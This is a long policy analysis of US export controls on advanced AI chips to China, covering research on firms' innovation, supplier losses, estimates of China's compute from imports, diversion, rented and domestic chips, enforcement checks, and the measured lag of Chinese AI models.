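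R&D intensity is a ratio, usually of R&D spending to sales or total assets, so it rises when a firm shrinks but its research spending stays the same. A 14 percent fall in the denominator is enough to produce the increase that Hu and colleagues found. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, tested this possibility with data from 2015 to 2022. Listed firms' total assets fell, but their R&D spending did not change significantly. Hayakawa and Yang suggest that earlier findings of higher intensity may reflect smaller firms rather than larger research programmes.

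A firm that protects its research budget while the rest of its business shrinks is still choosing to prioritize research, and that may help it recover. But this is weaker evidence that export controls stimulate research than the headline percentages make it seem.

The telecommunications company Huawei is the usual example of a firm that responded to export controls with more research, but its R&D budget grew more slowly after its 2019 listing than before. According to figures in Hayakawa and Yang, it spent 101.5 billion yuan on R&D in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022. It had spent 59.6 billion in 2015. Its budget therefore grew by about 19 percent a year in the three years before the listing and by about 12 percent a year in the four years after. Nobody knows what Huawei would have spent without the listing, but the rise alone is not evidence that export controls caused it.

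Hayakawa and Yang found that firms facing a presumption of denial received more government subsidies after they were listed. Firms whose suppliers could still get licences case by case built up their inventories instead, probably because they expected the rules might tighten.

Firms' responses may also change over time. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, studied publicly traded companies from 2010 to 2017. Export-control listings harmed innovation at first, partly because firms had to use lower-quality imports and lost business overseas. In the longer run, the firms invested more in their own research.

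### What happened to suppliers

Export controls also deprive American suppliers of customers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared American firms whose Chinese customers had come under restrictions with firms of similar size in the same industry that sold to other Chinese customers. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent more than expected from market movements. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together the suppliers lost about $130 billion. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell, and in the following three years they did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries.

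Many suppliers cut more ties than the law required. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that affected suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any restricted list, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships with Chinese firms. Suppliers may have feared that other customers would pass the goods on to a restricted firm or would be the next to face controls.

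This caution complicates the studies of Chinese firms because they use unlisted companies as the control group. If those companies also lost American suppliers, the comparison understates the effect of a listing. Patent data also suggest that listings affect unlisted firms. Cao and colleagues found that unlisted firms in the same technology fields as important listed firms filed about 7 percent fewer patents after the listings.

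Crosignani and colleagues found that the restricted Chinese firms formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers and that their existing suppliers from outside the United States earned more revenue. The researchers cite the Dutch company ASML, whose chipmaking machines Chinese firms bought in larger numbers until the Netherlands restricted sales as well. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a study presented by Peking University's business school, found that the share prices of Chinese suppliers rose by 3.48 percent around a listing, while those of American suppliers fell by 2.93 percent. The rise indicates that investors expected Chinese suppliers to benefit, but not whether those suppliers, including chipmakers, could produce what their new customers needed.

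Firms that supply a restricted technology may respond differently from firms that use it. Cao and colleagues used patent citations to trace which technology fields rely on which others. Patenting rose in fields that the restricted fields rely on and fell in fields that rely on the restricted ones, though the pattern was uneven for high-tech patents. The increase matches what Liu and colleagues found among domestic suppliers. In AI, a similar pattern would mean more invention among companies that supply chipmakers and less among developers that need the chips.

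The listings also hurt research at American firms that had worked with Chinese inventors. In the affected technology fields, these firms filed about 6 percent fewer patents, while other American firms filed more. Cao and colleagues found no clear change in the total number of patents from American inventors.

### Why the findings differ

The studies use different definitions of a restricted firm and of innovation, which explains much of the disagreement.

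| Study | What the US restricted | Years of data | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 59 product codes | 2000–2013 | R&D spending; patent applications | Up 49.1%; up 41.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Individual firms | 2006–2021 | Patent applications; the same, adjusted for quality | Down 9.9%; down 14.0% |
| Albertson and colleagues | Individual firms | 2012–2024 | Revenue | Down 58% |
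| Hu and colleagues | Individual firms | 2013–2022 | R&D intensity | Up 16.58% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Individual firms | 2015–2022 | R&D spending | No significant change |

An importer affected by the China Rule lost certain inputs but kept its customers, its foreign research partners and its access to most other American goods. Its sales were only 3.4 percent lower, so it could still pay for more research. A firm on the Entity List might lose more than half its revenue just when it needed to redesign its products.

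Losing an experienced collaborator also differs from losing access to a machine, because the firm loses some of the knowledge it would need to make a substitute. When a firm can't buy a machine, its engineers still know what they have to replace, and anyone who makes a substitute has a waiting customer. This explanation is consistent with the split that Cao and colleagues found, in which listed firms without American collaborators filed more patents, much like the importers of 2007. The two studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest.

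Subsidies can hide the effect of a shortage. When the Chinese government gives a restricted firm more money, the firm's research budget reflects both the export control and the government's response. An estimate that combines the two is useful to an American official who expects the same response to future controls, but it doesn't show that scarcity by itself makes firms more inventive. It also leaves out what else the government could have bought with the money.

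Counting patents is a poor way to compare innovation, because one patent may protect a breakthrough and another a small change to a component. Liu and colleagues checked whether patents were granted but, unlike Cao and colleagues, did not weight them by citations. Citations to a firm's patents may fall, however, even if its inventions are as good as before, because foreign inventors may stop citing a firm they no longer work with.

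The effect of the study period is less clear. Liu and colleagues followed firms for six years after the rule and found that the increase in innovation grew over time. Many of the firms in the World Bank study had been on the list for only two or three years, so its results may reflect the early slump that Yu and colleagues describe. A later recovery is possible, but the revenue losses that Albertson and colleagues measured were still growing after five years.

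The chip controls introduced in 2022 restrict products, as the China Rule does. But they cover goods with few close substitutes, and several of the affected companies are also on the Entity List, so neither set of results applies directly to AI.

### Do export controls speed up Chinese innovation?

Critics of export controls often say that they spur Chinese innovation. *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis, says the controls appear to be "boomeranging". It cites the New York Fed's estimate of American losses and a study in which Chinese manufacturers produced more high-quality innovations after restrictions on dual-use technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on the lessons of Cold War export controls, describes Huawei as having come back "arguably stronger" through its own innovation and new product lines.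 Liu and colleagues also conclude that export controls can accelerate the innovation they are meant to suppress.

*Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, accepts that American companies lose sales because of the controls. It argues that their position relative to competitors matters more than the sales, and that the greater danger is foreign suppliers undercutting the controls. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about lost sales, provided the lost revenue doesn't also slow American research. The argument doesn't settle whether Chinese firms advance faster under controls, which is a separate empirical question.

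The 2007 evidence supports a narrower claim than the critics make. Chinese firms that lost imports probably worked harder on related technology, but it is unknown whether this put them ahead of where they would otherwise have been. A firm that used to buy an American machine might spend three years designing a worse one. Its R&D spending, patents and number of inventors would all rise while its production fell three years behind. Those three measures would look the same if the firm had designed a better machine. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the extra innovation led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

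In the earlier example from the simple model of delay, a fivefold cut in compute caused a delay of about 7 months. If the shortage also pushed the developer's engineers to raise efficiency growth from threefold to fourfold a year, a capability that was two years away would arrive about 4 months late, and one more than about five and a half years away would arrive earlier than without controls. Export controls could therefore bring some capabilities sooner in the long run, but only if the extra effort kept progress faster for years. A single jump in R&D spending or patents doesn't show that the faster progress would last.

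None of these studies records when a firm gained an AI capability. They measure outcomes using annual accounts, trade figures, share prices and patent filings, and most of the firms are manufacturers that do not train advanced models. Repeating the 2007 comparison for AI chips would also be difficult, because it was possible only because BIS had proposed restricting 18 products and then did not restrict them. The October 2022 rule applied to every Chinese buyer of the most advanced chips, so there is no obvious comparison group of Chinese developers that still had normal access to them.

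## How many controlled chips reach Chinese developers

In the simple model, the delay from chip controls depends on how much they cut a developer's compute. Researchers can't get that figure from patents or company accounts, so they try to count chips. Chinese developers can get computing power from legal imports, chips illegally diverted to China, chips rented abroad and chips made in China.

Chips vary so much in power that simply counting them is misleading. Most estimates instead use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. In *AI Chip Owners*, the research institute Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a Google chip with 2.3 times the H100's rate counts as 2.3 H100s. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, and it overstates the performance of chips that rarely reach their peak rate.

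In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that all four sources total about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about a seventh of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers have supplied worldwide. Most of China's total comes from Chinese-made and rented chips.

A total that includes both rented and diverted chips can easily count the same chip twice. A processor that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia counts as remote access, but it becomes a diverted chip if someone later moves it to China illegally. Ownership figures don't solve this problem. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them and leaves diverted chips out of its ownership data.

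### Licensed imports

About a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Most were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to keep them under the control thresholds. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the US ban in April 2025, but because the chips are weaker, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts them as only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The United States lifted the ban that July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

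Exports of the far stronger H200 could have changed how much computing power reached Chinese developers. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The approvals covered H200s and AMD's MI325X. Tencent was to receive 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

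An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, and an MI325X has about 1.3 times as much. The approved chips therefore amount to between 0.88 and 1.16 million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally imported or made the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, so full delivery would have raised that supply by at least 70 percent.

Hardly any of the H200 chips approved for China arrived. In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By May about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy them, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House committee that there had been "very few shipments against licenses" (South China Morning Post, *US says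 Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*). The department was still approving new buyers then, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By November Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips.

American conditions explain part of the shortfall. Besides the testing and customer screening, the January rule capped exports to China at half of what the seller sold at home, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). But much of the resistance came from Beijing. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that the Chinese government at first opposed H200 imports and then let a small number of companies buy capped quantities. Nvidia had chips to sell, and took a $400 million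 charge for excess H200 stock in the first half of the year because the approval came late.

American controls therefore explain only part of the shortage of foreign chips in 2026. Even if Washington had dropped every condition, Beijing would probably still have limited purchases to protect its own chipmakers. But Beijing might never have adopted such a policy without the earlier controls, which led it to avoid depending on American suppliers. How much of the shortage is due to the controls depends on whether the comparison starts in 2022 or in 2026.

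### Diverted chips

Diverted chips don't appear in any official total. Epoch AI estimates their number in two ways, from how many chips have left legitimate supply chains abroad and from how many are on sale inside China. Nearly every diverted chip must pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

Epoch AI compiled allegations of illegal chip exports to China from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power. In the larger case, the US Justice Department alleges that employees of the American server maker Supermicro directed $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a company that was sending it on to China. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China, but other passages suggest that at least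 half of the total did. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations.

The other large case concerns Megaspeed, which BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026. Epoch AI relies on press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, and Epoch AI's range for this case starts at zero.

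The official record is more limited. In a joint statement quoted in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments said they had opened an investigation into possible violations in 2024, that Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary was added to the list the same day, says that the subsidiary has never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing.

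To estimate the total from these allegations, Epoch AI assumes that about 80 percent of the reporting is accurate, then scales up to account for undetected diversion. Its central guess is that investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all diverted chips, with a range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 60 percent as the upper end). This guess affects the total more than anything else in the calculation. If the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents were all real, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply a total of about 350,000, and a rate of 10 percent would imply 2.8 million. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are not obviously similar to chip smuggling.

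The institute estimates the Chinese side by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. It assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for chips that never reach the open market. The median estimate through 2025 is 530,000 H100-equivalents from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side. Epoch AI combines the two into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

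Other estimates are similar, though they are not independent. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 figure at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended that estimate to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also used the CNAS method to count sellers, so if CNAS misjudged the Chinese market, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. The totals differ mostly because of the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips diverted in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, each of which counts as more than two H100s.

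Customs data offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale diversion, though countries' trade records often disagree for reasons unrelated to diversion. Studies of individual shipments find much less diversion. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, identified 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. The shipment records confirm that diversion happens, but they can't be used to estimate its scale.

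Sources also disagree about how much the Megaspeed listing will change. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, argues that the listing has almost no effect because a Taiwanese company makes Nvidia's chips and the Commerce Department left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware replies that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so license applications to supply them to Megaspeed now face a presumption of denial. This convincingly answers McGuire's objection for advanced chips, but not for weaker ones.

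### Remote access and the rule of November 2026

After the 2022 controls, data centres in Southeast Asia increasingly rented computing power to Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites these figures from Nikkei Asia without a range or a method, so they are hard to assess.

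The theoretical upper limit is much higher. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, about 9 million were available for anyone to rent. This excludes chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, and capacity set aside for the leading American laboratories. The remaining chips serve customers all over the world, so the estimate limits how much Chinese companies could have rented but doesn't show how much they did rent. Cloud companies know who their customers are but don't publish the information.

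The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 should produce some of it. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or some twenty other countries under US arms embargoes. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of these places. A guide in the National Law Review (2026) works out what the threshold means in hardware:

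| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold covers clusters far too small to train a frontier model, but a university group or a small business could stay below it. It applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work. It excludes systems that only recommend products or content to users, and BIS will review other applications case by case.

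"Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness that something is highly probable. The supplier must collect the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the restricted use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also necessary when someone uses the rented chips to train a model for a covered company. The rule therefore covers some cases in which the Chinese customer never uses the computing power itself.

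The rule also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where US officials see a high risk that buyers will send them on. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if BIS receives the required monthly reports, according to the National Law Review. The limit on Chinese customers still applies to them.

The rule's text does not cover chips inside the United States, because they have not been exported. According to the National Law Review, a Chinese company that rents from an American site is therefore not covered, although it may be using the same hardware. BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited sending chips to foreign data centres used mainly by a Chinese company, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice on renting out computing capacity.

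It is too early to measure the rule's effect. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If BIS refuses most of them, IFP's forecast of a third of China's capacity by the end of 2027 will look much too high. If it approves most of them, the rule will mainly give officials better information.

### Chips made in China

Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, designs the Ascend series and relies mostly on SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, to manufacture it. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts shipments at 507,000 units in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's earlier report cited only 200,000 of the main model for 2024. The two figures for 2024 may not cover the same units, but such a large disagreement about a past year is a reason to be cautious about forecasts.

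SMIC's most advanced processes have poor yields, meaning that too few of the chips on each wafer work. SemiAnalysis blames immature technology, export controls and the size of the Ascend AI chip, since a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. SMIC has therefore given most of its advanced capacity to smaller phone processors, which make better business sense. It could shift that capacity to AI chips if the government or the market made it worthwhile.

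Memory now limits China's production of AI chips more than processors do. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor, and Chinese firms can't yet make much of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

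*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches a similar result. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, and still finds that they provide only 5, 4 and 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. The paper calls this assumption very aggressive and says that 800,000 is double the highest public estimate. But SemiAnalysis' figure for 2025 is almost the same, so the assumption for that year may have been right. The conclusion still holds, because Nvidia is increasing both the number and the power of its chips.

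Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that these chips give Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. The estimate is based on satellite images of the site's cooling equipment, company statements and what is known of chip supply.

Market shares can make China's domestic chip supply look much stronger than it is, because a domestic supplier's share rises when foreign chips can't get in, even if it makes no more than before. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34 to 21 percent, The Korea Times reports. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI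 chip crown in 2026* (2026). But Chinese companies wanted 3.4 million American chips in the same period, which suggests that Huawei was not meeting their needs. DeepSeek plans to train its next main model on Huawei's Ascend 950, while other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software for training, Singh reports.

The controls may have sped up domestic substitution even if it has not filled the gap. In *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argues that this speedup has been their main effect. Beijing had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips for decades, with little success, because foreign ones were better. The controls gave companies their own reason to switch by making foreign supplies unreliable. Chinese toolmakers held about 10 to 15 percent of the home market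 for chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened, 25 percent in 2024, and 35 percent in 2025.

The timing fits the argument, but China had spent an estimated $150 billion in public money on its chip industry since 2014, and some of that investment would have produced results anyway. CSIS itself notes that the gains in equipment probably come from sales of tools for making older kinds of chip. Those chips matter little for AI. CSIS also accepts that, in the near term, the equipment controls have kept Chinese factories from going beyond the 7-nanometre generation, which is several years behind the leading edge.

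IFP argues the opposite, that selling more American chips would barely slow China's switch to domestic ones. It says Huawei can't supply even its home market because it lacks advanced manufacturing equipment, and that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States sold. Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports the second point. The first is weaker than it sounds, because gaps in the controls have let Chinese firms buy chipmaking equipment legally. A House investigation described in Quartz's *China gets around U.S. chip export rules, lawmakers warn* found that American, Japanese and Dutch companies sold $38 billion of this equipment to Chinese firms in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. Some of the sales came from foreign companies whose governments allowed sales that Washington had barred American firms from making.

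CSIS and IFP are partly describing different controls. A ban on chips sends customers to Huawei, while a ban on equipment and memory limits how many chips Huawei can sell them. The evidence fits both effects. Chinese developers have probably switched to domestic chips faster than they would have without controls, but those chips still supply far less computing power than open trade with Nvidia would.

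### Adding up the sources

The estimates cover different dates, and nobody has published a range for every source, so the sum is approximate.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips, to end of 2025 | About 1.2 million | Not given | Implied by Epoch AI |
| Diverted chips, to end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI, from alleged cases and market reports |
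| Remote access, end of 2026 | A quarter of the total | Not given | IFP, cited by Singh |
| H200 and MI325X chips, December 2025 to May 2026 | 0.88 to 1.16 million approved, very few delivered | Not applicable | House committee, cited by Outlook India |
| All four sources together | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | ChinaTalk |

According to Epoch AI's figures, about 1.9 million H100-equivalents were inside China at the end of 2025. Subtracting this from ChinaTalk's total leaves about 900,000 for remote access, or a third of the total. If remote access made up a quarter of the total, as IFP expects for 2026, it would add only about 600,000 to the 1.9 million inside China.

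Other methods give results of the same order of magnitude. Epoch AI's analysis of customs and production data finds that about 10 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in China. That is close to a stock of 1.9 million out of 20 million, and it excludes chips rented abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts China's share at 15 percent in March 2025, but its dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. ChinaTalk's demand-side version of *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total from the amount of AI work that Chinese companies do. Its central assumption is that 20 percent of China's chips are running at any moment, and each percentage point of error in that figure changes the total by roughly 186,000 H100-equivalents.

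The simple model can give a rough estimate of how much these leaks shorten the delay. Diverted chips increased the stock from 1.2 million to about 1.9 million, a factor of 1.55. At the illustrative fifteenfold yearly growth used earlier, this shortens the delay by about two months, or by one to four months across Epoch AI's range. Using ChinaTalk's total, diversion and remote access together shorten it by a little under four months. Stopping both completely would restore that much delay if nothing else changed, but developers would probably respond by buying more Chinese chips.

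The size of the whole delay is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without controls. Adding the 3.4 million they sought in six months to ChinaTalk's total would multiply it by at least 2.2, which corresponds to about three and a half months in the model. This could overstate the delay, because buyers may have asked for more than they expected to get, and with legal supplies available they would have had less reason to rent chips or buy diverted ones. It could also understate the delay, because the applications cover only half a year, and without controls Chinese companies would have had since 2022 to build up their stocks.

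### How officials check whether controls work

Licence records are the most direct evidence that BIS has, and Congress has often used them to criticise it. In 2021 a House committee released documents showing that BIS had approved 301 licences, worth almost $103 billion, for suppliers to Huawei and SMIC in about six months. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reports BIS's reply that approvals alone are not enough to judge its policy or establish what the two companies received. The undelivered H200s later supported this. ExecutiveGov's *Rep. Mike McCaul Launches Review of Commerce Agency Over Export Control Licenses* (2023) reports the committee chairman's complaint that year that BIS had refused less than 1 percent of applications in a similar snapshot. A low refusal rate can mean that officials are lenient, or that exporters don't apply when they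 expect a refusal. The records also leave out diverted chips and sales that need no licence.

End-use checks are visits to a buyer, before or after a shipment, to see whether the goods are where they should be and are being used as promised. They can reveal that a chip is missing but not necessarily where it went, as in Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites. They also depend on knowing who the buyer is. China's main nuclear weapons research institute has been under US export restrictions since 1997, but a Wall Street Journal investigation cited by ExecutiveGov found that the institute had bought Intel and Nvidia chips from resellers since 2020. BIS said that for mass-market products, "full visibility on ultimate end users is a large undertaking". Checks can also be slow to produce results. More than two years may have passed between the start of the Megaspeed investigation in 2024 and the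 company's listing.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can examine whether BIS has enough staff, follows its own procedures and acts on what its checks find. An audit may reveal weak enforcement that outside researchers could not see. But it would not establish whether the controls delay anyone, because a well-run programme can fail to do so and a poorly run one may still have some effect.

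In a foreign-availability review, officials ask whether the buyer could get a comparable product elsewhere in sufficient quantity. BIS considered this in 2007 when it dropped 18 product codes from the China Rule. The answer depends on what counts as comparable and sufficient. A reviewer who looked at Huawei's share of the Chinese market in 2026 might conclude that the American controls had become pointless, while one who looked at its total output would conclude the opposite. The review also covers only one point in time, and a product that is unavailable abroad when the control begins may be easy to find three years later, partly because the control gave foreign suppliers a new market.

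The Chip Security Act, which is still a proposal, would require location checks on chips. With such checks, officials might have learned within weeks whether Megaspeed's missing processors had left Malaysia. The checks would do little about chips sold before they began, and a chip that stops reporting may be in China, in storage or broken. They also can't identify a person using a chip from another country, so officials would still depend on the customer records that the remote-access rule requires.

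## Whether the gap between Chinese and American models shows an effect

If a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back, their models should trail those of American rivals with far more computing power. Chinese models do trail by about four to eight months, according to most estimates from 2026. But the lag could have other causes, and its size depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Other useful evidence includes the hardware Chinese developers train on, how quickly they can serve customers, and how programmers reacted when US policy changed.

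### The measured lags

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many standard tests into one number. American developers have built every model that has led the index since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months.

Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whichever country they come from. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months in the first five months of 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the leading model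 in as few as 5 percent of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have a higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

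probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI scores models' ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task whose difficulty equals DeepSeek V4's ability, DeepSeek V4 should succeed half the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent of the time.

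CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. Those precautions matter because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so critics might suspect it of wanting to find a large gap.

A later evaluation found a smaller gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

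Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published similar results for cyber tasks in July 2026. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks that each tested a specific skill. It was almost seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from few networks. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found lags of 6 to 10 months.

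| Evaluator | Comparison | Tasks | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American | Composite index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed | Composite index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed | Composite index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | Chinese and American | Five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
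| CAISI | Chinese and American | Several fields; cyber only | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| AISI | Open and closed | Cyber | Models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Open and closed | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |

The British and American institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but the gap was large. In one benchmark, models try to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, full control over what the target runs, while the most capable models reached it for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models, and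 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. It did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, read these results as evidence that the gap is "real but narrowing". The results support the claim that there is a gap, but they don't establish that it is narrowing. Kimi K3 was better than the previous best open-weight model, but American models were also improving, and one assessment can't show which side improved faster.

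### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers define the lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in April 2026, slightly above the 150.0 of GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. China took at most eight months to match GPT-5. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 would have been close to the frontier five months before its release. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls these two measures forward-looking and backward-looking. The time needed to match a given American model is closer to the delay that export controls are meant to cause.

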